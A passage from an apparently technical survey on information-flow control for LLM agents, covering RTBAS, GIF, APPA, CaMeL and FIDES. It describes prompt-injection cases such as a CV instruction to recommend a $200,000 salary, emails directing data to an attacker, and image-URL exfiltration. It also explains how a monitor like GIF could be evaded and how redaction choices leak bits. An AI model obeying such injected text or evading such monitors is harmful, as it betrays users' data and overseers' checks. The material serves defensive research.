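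Cecchetti and colleagues trace the error to the endorsement, which treats the guess as the attacker's own choice even though it may contain something the attacker could not read. They propose transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if the people who could have written it could also read it. This condition rejects the checker above. If the programmer labels the guess (U, L) instead, the endorsement is allowed, but code can no longer pass the password as a guess because H ⋢ L. With more detailed labels, the guess only has to be readable by the person who made it.

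Nonmalleable information flow combines this restriction with robust declassification. Take U to mean that the attacker could have influenced the data, and H to mean that the attacker cannot read it. The rules are then:

| Label | May a program declassify it? | May a program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| (T, H) | yes | already trusted |
| (U, L) | already public | yes |
| (U, H) | no | no |

The decision to declassify or endorse must also depend only on trusted, public data. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that data labelled (U, H) stays untrusted and secret in every program that their type system accepts. The mailbox summary has this label, so such a program could not release it to the stranger or treat it as trusted.

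The term "malleable" comes from cryptography, where it describes an encryption scheme that lets somebody change an encrypted message into a related one without reading it. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar attack on a sealed-bid auction. Alice's bid has a label that hides its value until both bidders agree to release it, but Bob's program may still compute with it. Bob submits `alice_bid + 1`. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Robust declassification doesn't prevent this, because both bids are trusted when the auctioneer releases them. Transparent endorsement prevents it because it forbids endorsing Bob's bid, which may depend on a value he can't read. The same rule blocks Wittbold and Johnson's attack on the cipher, in which a secret user chooses each message after seeing the random key.

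Transparent endorsement reverses the roles of secrecy and trust in the four-run test. If Q(v, w) is the trusted result of a program, the requirement is roughly that

Q(v₁, w₁) = Q(v₁, w₂) exactly when Q(v₂, w₁) = Q(v₂, w₂).

A secret must not determine whether an attacker can influence trusted data. The combined condition applies both tests at each step of a run. For the declassification test, it compares attacks only if they have led to the same endorsed values so far, so a properly endorsed guess may affect a later release.

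The four-run test also needs an exception for what Cecchetti and colleagues call inept attacks. Suppose a program uses a secret bit to choose which of two attacker-supplied values to publish. An attacker learns the bit by supplying two different values, but learns nothing by supplying the same value twice. The simple test would report a violation, even though the program releases the bit by design and the second attack fails only because of the attacker's choice of values. The full definition excludes such inputs.

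How endorsement affects secrecy depends on the language. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) acknowledges that neither its language nor earlier definitions of robust declassification generally prevent malleable flows once endorsement is allowed. In Garby and colleagues' language for agents, endorsing data does not weaken the confidentiality guarantee.

### How much does a release reveal?

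Even the repaired password checker reveals some information with each guess. Quantitative information flow measures how much, in bits. Let S be the secret and O the output the attacker sees. All logarithms are base 2.

The older measure uses Shannon entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a value:

H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log p(s)

Shannon leakage = H(S) − H(S | O)

Here H(S | O) is the attacker's remaining uncertainty about S after seeing the output, averaged over the possible outputs. If the program is deterministic and S is its only input, the leakage equals H(O), the uncertainty about the output.

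Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, presents an alternative by Smith, based on the chance of guessing the secret in one attempt. Before the program runs, an attacker's best chance is the probability of the most likely secret, V(S). Afterwards, it is the average of the best chances for each output, V(S | O):

V(S) = maxₛ p(s)

V(S | O) = Σₒ p(o) maxₛ p(s | o)

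Min-entropy leakage = log (V(S | O) / V(S))

Suppose that a bank assigns four-digit PINs uniformly at random, and an attacker tests one guess. The answer is "yes" with probability 1/10,000 and "no" otherwise. The Shannon leakage is

(1/10,000) log 10,000 + (9,999/10,000) log (10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

For min-entropy, the attacker's chance before the test is 1/10,000. After a "yes" the attacker knows the PIN, and after a "no" there are 9,999 possibilities left. The chance after the test is therefore

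(1/10,000) × 1 + (9,999/10,000) × (1/9,999) = 2/10,000.

The chance has doubled, so the leakage is log 2 = 1 bit.

The Shannon figure is small because the answer is nearly always "no", which removes only one of 10,000 possibilities. The min-entropy figure is larger because it compares two small probabilities, and the test in effect gives the attacker a second attempt. Under a policy that allowed at most 0.01 bits of leakage per test, this test would be acceptable by the Shannon measure but not by min-entropy.

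Shannon leakage can badly understate the danger of a rare but complete disclosure. Take a random 64-bit secret `s` and this program, based on Smith's example:

```
if s % 8 == 0: publish(s)
else: publish(1)
```

Compare it with a program that always publishes the last nine bits of `s`:

| | First program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | about 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing `s` afterwards | slightly over 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
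| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

The nine-bit program is slightly worse by Shannon leakage, but an attacker with one attempt would almost certainly fail against it and would succeed about one time in eight against the first program. Min-entropy gives the better ranking when the concern is whether somebody can use a stolen secret immediately.

However, *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) warns that min-entropy can also give counterintuitive results. For a deterministic program and a uniformly distributed secret, min-entropy leakage depends only on the number of possible outputs. Asking whether the PIN is below 5,000 therefore leaks 1 bit, the same as testing a single PIN. But an attacker who repeatedly asks which half of the remaining range contains the PIN will find it within 14 questions, while one who tests PINs individually needs about 5,000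 attempts on average. Shannon leakage reflects this difference, since the first question about halves leaks 1 bit and the first tested PIN leaks 0.0015 bits. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over which of the two measures to use, and treats attackers who adapt their questions to earlier answers as a separate issue.

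Both measures also depend on how likely each secret is. Suppose customers choose their own PINs, one in ten chooses 1234, and the other PINs are equally common. Testing 1234 now leaks about 0.47 bits by Shannon's measure but only about 0.0013 bits by min-entropy. The second figure is low because an attacker with one attempt would have guessed 1234 anyway, and the test raises the chance of success only from 10% to about 10.01%. A bank that looked only at min-entropy leakage would conclude the test was almost harmless, even though an attacker could still get into one account in ten on the first attempt.

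## Why do labels spread over everything a language model writes?

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, it converts everything in its context into lists of numbers called embeddings, combines them through many layers of arithmetic, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token in the context may therefore affect any later one, even if only weakly.

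Suppose the context holds three documents and the user's request concerns only the first two. Changing a word in the third might move the probability of the next token from 0.62 to 0.61. Even a change too small to notice counts as a flow under probabilistic noninterference. If the third document were worded differently, the same model might copy all of it into the answer. Labels don't record wording, so a rule based only on labels has to allow for the worst case. The only such rule that is safe for every model and every context gives each output the join of the labels of everything in the context.

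### Three documents and one reader

Let the labels be sets of permitted readers. A, B and C may read the first document, B, C and D the second, and C and D the third. The join of reader sets is their intersection:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} ∩ {C, D} = {C}

If a model writes a summary with all three documents in its context, only C may read the summary, even if every sentence in it comes from the first two documents, which B may read.

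Ordinary code avoids this because its text shows which inputs a result can depend on. From `summary = doc1 + doc2`, a compiler can determine that the summary does not depend on the third document. *SPA* applies this to agents by having the system check a written plan. Each step's label is the join of the program-counter label and the labels of the variables named in that step. A language model has no equivalent text to inspect, because it runs the same arithmetic over the whole context for every request.

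| Documents that the result uses | Readers if a program names only those | Readers if a model has all three in its context |
|---|---|---|
| first | A, B, C | C |
| first and second | B, C | C |
| all three | C | C |

Opening more documents can only reduce the set of people allowed to read the assistant's output. If C is the user and the assistant opens only documents she may read, she will always be allowed to read its answers. But after enough documents, she may be the only person it can send anything to.

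### One email blocks what comes after it

Trust labels spread in the same way. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail and then add a Friday dentist's appointment to her calendar. Under the policy, only trusted data may influence changes to the calendar.

| Step | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|
| The user makes her request | (T, L) |
| The assistant reads a stranger's email | (U, L) |
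| It summarises the mail for her | (U, L) |
| It generates a call to add the appointment | (U, L), so the monitor refuses the call |

As with the mailbox summary, the monitor refuses because the email is already in the context, although the appointment itself came from the user.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that once a call fails a requirement on trust or on permitted readers, no further reads can make it pass, even if the data is trusted. They also show that a conversation can lose its permissions in a few steps. With four people and two levels of trust, its label can tighten at most five times before it reaches the most restrictive one.

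Some of these refusals are correct. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list comes from an untrusted website, so even perfect tracking would label the purchase as untrusted. In such cases, the paper's system asks the user. Better tracking can help only where the label records a dependence that isn't there, as with the dentist's appointment.

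### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed giving an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. Going by the descriptions that Zhong and colleagues and Costa and colleagues give, the method has three steps:

1. Generate an answer from the whole context.
2. Look for a smaller set of inputs from which the model gives a similar answer.
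3. Generate the answer again from that smaller set, and label it with the join of those inputs' labels.

In the example with three documents, the model might write nearly the same summary from the first two alone. If so, the system returns the new summary with the label {B, C}, and C can send it to B. The system must return the new summary rather than put the narrower label on the original, because the original could still contain something from the third document.

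The search takes a lot of computation, since even ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets. According to Zhong and colleagues, the computation in an optimised version depends on the number of levels in the lattice rather than the number of documents, but a typical lattice of four to six levels still needs 16 to 64 additional model calls.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested two versions of the new method. One puts retrieved documents in the prompt. The other uses a k-nearest-neighbours language model, which looks up similar passages in a store of text and uses them to adjust the probabilities of the next token. They compared the method with introspection, in which the model itself predicts what label its output should have. In an agent setting, the new method gave a more permissive label in more than 85% of cases. This is evidence that many inputs are unnecessary, but it doesn't show how much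 an observer could learn from the system's choice of inputs.

### Screening and redacting

RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, replaces the search with a prediction. Before the model generates its next tool call, a component called the screener reads the history and marks the parts it considers relevant. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. It joins the labels of the relevant parts to get a label *l*.
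2. It redacts every part of the history whose label may not flow to *l*.
3. The model generates the call from what remains.
4. The monitor checks *l* against the policy and asks the user if the call would violate it.
5. The result of the call gets the join of *l* and the tool's own label.

If the screener marks the first two documents, *l* is {B, C}. The system redacts the third document because B may not read it. For the dentist's appointment, the screener should mark only the user's request. The system then redacts the stranger's email, and the call goes through with the label T.

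Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the history divided into numbered regions and lists the regions that matter. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much worse a model would predict a given output token if one input token were hidden. The agent drafts its next message, and a small open model computes the scores for that draft. A neural network then uses the scores to classify each region. This classifier was right 81% of the time on held-out examples.

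Redaction makes the screener's errors much less dangerous. If the label depended on the screener alone, an accuracy of 81% would be alarming. With redaction, the model can't write down salaries from a file the screener wrongly leaves out, because it doesn't see them. When the screener wrongly includes the file, the user gets an unnecessary question. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes can reduce the agent's usefulness but can't compromise security.

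AgentDojo is a benchmark that measures how many user tasks an agent completes and how many prompt injections succeed. In a test on 629 combinations of a user task and an attack from this benchmark, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. One further injection appeared in text written by the user, which the system labelled as trusted and didn't track. Compared with an undefended agent, task completion under attack fell by less than 1% when the model did the screening and by 3% when attention scores were used. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4% respectively. These losses are probably larger than they would be in use, since the experiment skipped every suspicious call instead of asking a user. But the attention classifier was trained on data from 40 AgentDojo test cases, so its results on that benchmark may overstate how well it works.

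The losses were greatest in the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where completion rates without attacks were only 22% and 33%. Many of those tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on its contents, so the labels correctly blocked them.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 test cases about private data. A system that asked the user before every call asked unnecessarily in 11 of them. RTBAS asked unnecessarily in three with the model as screener and six with attention scores, and both versions failed to ask in four cases where they should have. Screening roughly doubled the average time on AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with attention scores and 9.7 with the model as screener.

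### What the choice of inputs reveals

Zhong and colleagues' argument covers the content of the model's output but not the decision about what to redact. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email her accountant the date of their next meeting, and to add a warning about the budget if any salary is above 100,000. If every salary is lower, the screener may judge the salary file irrelevant, so the system redacts it and sends the email. If one salary is higher, the screener marks the file, the label becomes H, and the monitor holds the email back. An accountant who knows the rule and receives the email learns that no salary is above 100,000.

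In symbols, the system computes

output = M(the inputs in S), where S = screen(all inputs).

Redaction ensures that, for a given S, the output doesn't depend on anything outside S. Noninterference also requires that S itself not depend on what the system left out. A strict analysis would therefore add the label of the screener's decision to the output. Since the screener read everything, that label is the join of all the inputs' labels, so the output gets the same label it would have had without redaction. The same objection applies to any method that reads all the inputs to decide which to drop, including a search for the smallest sufficient subset. It is closely related to Fenton's example, where a label that depends on a secret reveals the secret.

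An untrusted message can influence the decision too. With only the labels T and U, its author gains little. The system never redacts trusted text, because trusted text may flow to either label, so an author who fools the screener can determine only whether the untrusted text stays in. That could get a legitimate call refused, or let a call proceed without taking the message into account when it should have. Richer lattices allow more outcomes, and a choice among *n* labels can carry up to log *n* bits.

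A leak of one bit per decision is small, but an agent makes many decisions, and the bits add up, as they do in CaMeL's retry loop. Garby and colleagues warn that ignoring control flow is most dangerous in languages where programs can treat data and control interchangeably, because an attacker can use control flow to leak data efficiently.

Zhong and colleagues partly avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker can't directly observe the arguments or results of tool calls. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger who planted text on a website, but not if the attacker is an accountant waiting for an email. Costa and colleagues, whose agent doesn't use screening, openly exclude leaks through the choice of actions from their guarantee. They prove explicit secrecy, which forbids direct flows of secrets but allows an observer to learn something from which tools the agent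 calls.

A system can avoid this leak by deciding which inputs to drop before reading them. If the user names the first two documents and asks for a summary of them, ordinary code can leave the third out of the context. The choice then depends only on her request, which is trusted and public. However, this requires someone to know in advance which documents matter, and people often use an assistant because they don't know.

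### Measuring influence in bits

Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University measure how much an input influences the output instead of classifying inputs as relevant or irrelevant. Their method, geometric information flow (GIF), adds a small amount of random noise to the embeddings of a span of text in the context and measures how the next-token probabilities change. If the probabilities barely change, the output reveals little about the span.

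Let *x* be the original embeddings of the span, *U* the random noise, and π(x + u) the model's probabilities for the next token when the noise is *u*. The model draws a token *Y* from them. The flow is the Shannon leakage from the noise to the token:

I(U; Y) = H(average of π(x + u)) − average of H(π(x + u))

If the noise doesn't change the model's token probabilities, the two terms are equal and the flow is zero. If different noise makes the model favour different tokens, the average distribution is more spread out than the individual ones, and the flow is positive.

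Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model. Štorek and colleagues therefore approximate the model near the actual prompt by a simpler channel, for which the answer is

GIF = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ).

Here τ is the size of the noise, and each λᵢ measures how strongly one independent direction of change in the span moves the output probabilities. If only one direction matters and τλ = 3, the score is ½ log 4 = 1 bit. Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow is at most the score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and note that this certifies the theorem under its assumptions, not any deployed model.

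In GIF's main example, an assistant screens job applicants for an employer whose instructions require five years of experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but his CV contains an instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant follows it. GIF estimates a flow of 82 bits from the injected instruction into the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's instructions and 16 from the rest of the context. These estimates show that the recommendation came mainly from the applicant's text, whereas ordinary labels would have marked it as untrusted whatever the CV said.

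Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open models. They ranked the context tokens by influence and counted how many of the top 50 belonged to a known injection or known private data. The figures below, averaged over the models, give the chance that a run with a violation scored higher than a run without one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Benchmark | GIF | Attention scores, as in RTBAS |
|---|---|---|
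| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (private data) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF was better on average, though attention scores did better on AgentDojo with one of the six models. Both were much weaker at detecting leaks of private data. The comparison covers only the ranking of tokens and doesn't test redaction, which is what makes errors in RTBAS tolerable.

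The test assumed that somebody already knew which tokens were malicious or private. In use, the system shows the one to three most influential spans to another language model, which allows or denies the action. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing only the top span used 63% to 73% fewer tokens than showing the whole history. Across all three benchmarks, the judging models performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as they did with the whole history. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could compute the influence scores for one 200 times larger, and this changed the detection results by less than one percentage point. These methods usefully reduce computation, but the final decision is again a model's judgement about text, so it has the weaknesses of any filter.

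### A low score and an attacker's options

A low GIF score doesn't bound what an attacker could achieve by choosing different text. Suppose a model ignores a stranger's messages unless they contain a certain phrase. A message about lunch would have a score near zero, because small changes to its embeddings leave the output almost unchanged. The stranger could still take control by sending the phrase. Štorek and colleagues say that their analysis is local and doesn't cover how the model behaves under arbitrary changes to the prompt. The noise doesn't turn one message into another, since most points near a word's embedding correspond to no word.

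The score describes the prompt that the model received, so a system has to compute it again for each prompt. It could then catch the stranger's phrase when it arrives, provided that successful attacks have high scores. The benchmark results suggest that they often do, but the formula gives a reason to doubt that they always will. When a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the λ values are proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. If two messages were equally able to shift the model's underlying preference, one that made the model almost certain could therefore receive a score about 250 times lower than one that left it undecided. The first message may have determined the output completely, but its score would be low because small changes to it no longer make a difference.

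The attacks in these benchmarks were not written to evade GIF. An attacker who knew about GIF could look for instructions that work while leaving the model certain, and the theorem doesn't rule out such instructions. Quantitative definitions of leakage for ordinary programs avoid this weakness by comparing outputs over all the values a secret might have. For a language model, that would mean comparing its outputs over every text the stranger could send.

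### Recovering from a refusal

APPA keeps the conservative rule but changes what happens when the rule blocks something. Kravchenko and colleagues represent a conversation's label as a set of readers and a level of trust. Before a tool call runs, the monitor works out the label the conversation would have afterwards and checks it against the policy. This matters when a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call, because the label before the call does not yet reflect the ledger's confidentiality. The monitor also checks the tool's actual result before adding it to the context.

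If the check fails, the monitor searches for registered ways to make the call acceptable and reports them to the agent. There are four kinds:

- **Prerequisite:** the agent first completes a required step, such as a review.
- **Ruling:** a person or program with the necessary authority approves this exact call, including its arguments. The approval doesn't change the conversation's label and can't be used again.
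- **Transformation:** trusted code produces a new version of the data, for example with names removed, or determines the label of data that had none.
- **Branch:** the agent reads the restrictive data in a temporary copy of the conversation and returns only a result.

The monitor could ask an authorised person to approve sending C's summary to B. A branch would have helped only if the assistant had opened it before reading the third document, because each branch starts with the label of the conversation it came from. A fresh label would let the assistant remove the restrictions on everything it had already read.

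Branches can keep an untrusted web page from restricting the rest of a job. Before reading the page, the agent specifies the form of the answer, such as a ticket number and one of a few severity levels. The main conversation receives only those values. An attacker who controls the page can still make the branch return a false severity, so the answer keeps the label U unless whoever deploys the system decides to treat it as trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues also warn that checking the answer's form does not declassify it, because even a choice from a short list can carry part of a secret.

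The evaluation of APPA used three models and two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks based on known threats to agents, and Bench-Corp has 20 office scenarios that test accumulating labels and recovery. APPA completed 64% to 77% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp scenarios, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. Since the runs repeated the same 44 tasks, they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent trials would be.

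On Bench-Corp, two configurations of Costa and colleagues' system completed only 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves, and acknowledge that the policies didn't express several of Bench-Corp's rules, such as who exactly may receive a message. Their experiments removing parts of APPA are a better test of recovery. With one of the models, task completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without suggested remedies, so the recovery routes accounted for most of the completed work. Still no attack succeeded, which shows that the labels and checks were enough to stop the attacks.

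APPA doesn't depend on an estimate of influence, so an attacker gains nothing by making a message look irrelevant. It guarantees that every release that fails the policy was explicitly approved, provided that the tool descriptions and the trusted code are correct. Kravchenko and colleagues say that this is not general noninterference, and they leave covert channels created by a malicious model out of scope. They also say that APPA could use more precise labels if somebody found a sound way to compute them.

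## How can an agent use untrusted text without being steered by it?

The mailbox assistant breaks its integrity rule because the same model reads the stranger's message and chooses whom to write to. A designer can give these jobs to two separate models. Willison (2023) proposed this design in a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, and several later systems build on it.

### A model with tools and a model without

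Willison's privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it is never given untrusted text. His quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may control any of its output. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them. It stores untrusted values under names such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the names.

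If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

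An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but can't trigger a tool call, because the model that reads the email has no tools. Willison allows one exception to the separation. When the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is in the set and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". Every new feature is another chance to let untrusted text through to the privileged model by mistake, which would undo the protection. The design also trusts whatever the user types or pastes. A malicious email could produce a "summary" telling the user to copy a block of scrambled text into a website to see a funny picture, and the block could contain the user's private data. Willison would also let an assistant display links and images only from approved addresses. A web address can contain stolen data,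 which the user's browser sends when it loads the image. He doubted that asking the user to approve each action would help much, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

### Planning from trusted results only

In Willison's example, the privileged model receives no tool results. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) let their equivalent, the planner, receive trusted results. The planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format that names the tool or model to use and its input, which can refer to an earlier result by number without containing it. Ordinary code called the executor then carries out the step, and it may pass untrusted data to a tool or to a fresh copy of a model. A security monitor gives the result the join of its inputs' labels. Before the planner writes its next step, the monitor loads only the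 results labelled T into the planner's context.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to read emails about budgets and notify her manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from colleagues she trusts and one from an attacker, who tells the assistant to send all the budgets to Mallory. The monitor labels each email separately, so the planner can read the colleagues' figures and decide whether to notify the manager. If the monitor gave the whole search result one label, it would have to hide those figures too, and the planner couldn't make that decision.

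Wu and colleagues also consider instructions that take effect some time after the agent reads them. A user asks an assistant to read a report from outside the company, send it to Alice and then delete it. The report contains an instruction that an assistant about to delete a file should delete every file in the directory. In an ordinary agent loop, the assistant reads and sends the report normally, then deletes all the files. A monitor that checked for odd behaviour right after the assistant opened the report would detect nothing. With the separate planner, the delay makes no difference because the report's text never enters the planner's context.

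Their theorem compares what the planner does when only untrusted information changes. Let q be the user's request, let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that the system might have access to, and let π be a sequence of steps. If Q₁ and Q₂ have the same trusted parts, then for every π,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

This is probabilistic noninterference with the plan as the trusted output. Rewriting the attacker's email may change a summary, but it doesn't change the probability of any plan. The proof treats the model as a black box and shows, for the planning and execution of each step, that untrusted information can't affect which step comes next. The theorem rules out only the attacker's influence on the plan, so the planner may still misread the request and choose a harmful step.

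The guarantee is limited by its assumptions. The planner writes a new step if the last one fails, so an email that crashes a tool might influence the plan. Wu and colleagues exclude such attacks on the availability of tools and models. Their labels also cover only integrity, so the design doesn't stop the planner from sending a secret to the wrong person by mistake. And the planner can't act on a stranger's email even when the user wants it to, for example by creating a calendar event when the email asks for a meeting.

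### Programs written before the reading starts

Protecting the plan doesn't protect the values that the plan uses. Willison illustrates the later system CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". In CaMeL, a privileged model turns such a request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the meeting notes. The program might be:

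```
notes = read_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
send_email(address, read_file(name))
```

Anyone who can add a line to the notes could replace Bob's address, and the agent would then follow its plan but send the document to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value according to its source and checks the labels before every tool call. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses to run the program's last line because the address came from untrusted notes. A better program would take the address from the user's own contacts. The notes would still determine which document Bob receives, so the policy should also require that Bob be allowed to read it.

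*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the network and the file system. A sandbox that allows email also allows a plausible-looking email caused by an injected instruction. CaMeL's checks can distinguish that email from a legitimate one when the data in the two emails came from different sources.

The labels also matter because a program written in advance can let text it reads later determine what the agent does. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks turned off and asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran, even though that model had seen no untrusted text.

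### The labelled loop in FIDES

Costa and colleagues call their own agent FIDES. Its planner doesn't write a complete program in advance. It keeps the ordinary agent loop and adds labels to it:

1. The software sends the conversation to the model and gives the response the join of the labels of everything in the conversation.
2. If the response is a tool call, the software replaces any variable names in the arguments with the stored values. Each value keeps its own label.
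3. The monitor checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, the software runs it.
4. The result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read. Any data that the tool may have changed gets the same label.
5. Before adding the result to the conversation, the software compares the label of each part with the conversation's label. It moves any part that would raise that label into a new variable and leaves only the variable's name.

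Suppose the conversation has the label (T, L) and the assistant fetches an email. The date is trusted because the mail server set it, but the body is untrusted because a stranger wrote it. The model sees the date and, in place of the body, a name such as `#read_emails_0.body`. If the conversation already had the label (U, L), the model could see the body too, since showing it would not make the label any worse. Willison's controller always hides untrusted content, whereas FIDES hides it only when showing it would reduce the agent's permissions.

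The variables also let a trusted call contain an untrusted argument. In a trusted conversation, the model can decide to send a message, choose the recipient, and include the stranger's text by naming the variable that holds it. In a plain labelled loop, the model writes the whole call after reading the email, so the loop can't distinguish the trusted call from its untrusted argument.

Costa and colleagues give two example policies as predicates on a tool call:

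- **Consequential actions:** the join of the labels of the call and all its arguments must be trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** if an argument has the permitted readers S and the call would send it to the people R, then R ⊆ S.

For example, suppose the user, her manager and the payroll office are allowed to read the salary file. The agent may email it to the manager, but not to the manager and a stranger together, because the stranger is in the set of recipients (R) but not in the set of permitted readers (S).

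A system that enforced only the predicate on consequential actions would have a form of robust declassification, because secrets could leave only in calls that no untrusted data had influenced. But taken literally, the predicate also forbids forwarding a stranger's email, which is an untrusted argument. Costa and colleagues note that a policy can require only the call and the recipient to be trusted, so the message body can be untrusted. The mailbox's integrity policy likewise exempts the wording of the summary.

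### Three tasks

The weaker rule makes it possible to follow three tasks through FIDES. In the simplest, the user asks the assistant to forward her latest three emails to somebody as a chat message. The agent makes these calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)
```

The request determines both calls and the recipient. The emails stay in a variable and the conversation stays trusted, so the message may go.

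If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES gives the planner a tool called `query_llm`, which sends a question and the contents of chosen variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarise these emails", input=#read_emails_0)
send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0)
```

One of the emails could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent would send it. A policy that required trusted arguments would prevent this, but it would also block the task itself.

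Costa and colleagues call both tasks data-independent, since one fixed sequence of tool calls works whatever the emails contain. For a task t and stored data d, let S(t, d) be the set of tool-call sequences that complete the task. The task is data-independent when some sequence belongs to S(t, d) for every possible d, or in symbols

⋂_d S(t, d) ≠ ∅.

Creating a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting is data-dependent. For some mailboxes the right sequence includes creating an event, and for others it doesn't, so the planner must learn something from the emails. FIDES keeps that to a single yes or no:

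```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Is there a meeting request?",
          input=#read_emails_0, output=bool)
inspect(#query_llm_0)
query_llm(prompt="Extract the event details",
          input=#read_emails_0, output=event_details)
set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

The setting `output=bool` uses constrained decoding, in which the software lets the model choose only tokens that fit the required format. The quarantined model can therefore answer only true or false, even if it is following malicious instructions in an email. The call to `inspect` then puts the answer into the planner's conversation. If the answer is true, the planner asks for the event details and passes them to the calendar by name, without ever reading them.

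The `inspect` call makes the conversation untrusted, so a strict integrity policy would still refuse to create the event. FIDES therefore adds the data's type to its label. Types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false values below choices from a list, which are below free text. After the `inspect` call, the conversation's label is (U, L) with the type `bool`. A policy can allow event creation under that label but refuse it under (U, L) with free text.

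| Task | Untrusted information that the planner sees | What a stranger can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Forward emails | none | the text forwarded |
| Summarise emails | none | the wording of the summary |
| Create a meeting if asked | one yes-or-no answer | whether the event exists, and its details |

The last cell of the table needs care if the event details include a guest list and the calendar sends invitations automatically, because a stranger can then decide who receives one. A company might let strangers choose a meeting's time but want the user to confirm the guests, which would need a separate rule for the guest-list argument.

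### How much a typed answer can carry

If the quarantined model sorts an email under one of eight tags, the tag carries up to

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Twenty such answers carry up to 20 × 3 = 60 bits, enough to distinguish 2⁶⁰ possibilities. Reaching this limit requires someone to control every answer and use all eight tags equally often, which an attacker who has taken over the quarantined model might manage. If an outsider can see the answers, 20 of them could reveal an eight-character password, which takes 56 bits at seven bits per character. Six would be enough to reveal the salary below 200,000 that took 18 yes-or-no answers to learn.

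The type lattice in FIDES doesn't record this accumulation. The join of a label with itself is the same label, so a conversation with twenty tags has the same type as a conversation with one. A designer who wants to cap the total has to count the answers separately or limit how many questions the planner may ask.

Short answers are nevertheless a good defence against injected instructions. The planner chooses the tags, so an attacker can influence which one is returned but can't add new words. Costa and colleagues say only that a true-or-false value is unlikely to cause a prompt injection, which is reasonable but unproven. The harm an attacker can do also depends little on how much information the answer carries. If the question is whether to pay an invoice, changing a single bit is enough to cause a wrong payment.

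Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because someone reviewing one run can't tell whether a value that passed was the harmless category the designer intended or a leak of the same type. Costa and colleagues did not use typed outputs in their tests, because most of the tasks didn't need them. In LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' language, programmers have to write each exception explicitly into the program. In their example, a model sorts an incoming email into a category, which becomes the subject of the reply. The mail tool requires a trusted subject, so the program first maps the model's answer to one of a short list of tags and then calls `endorse` on the tag, a call that a reviewer can find by searching the program.

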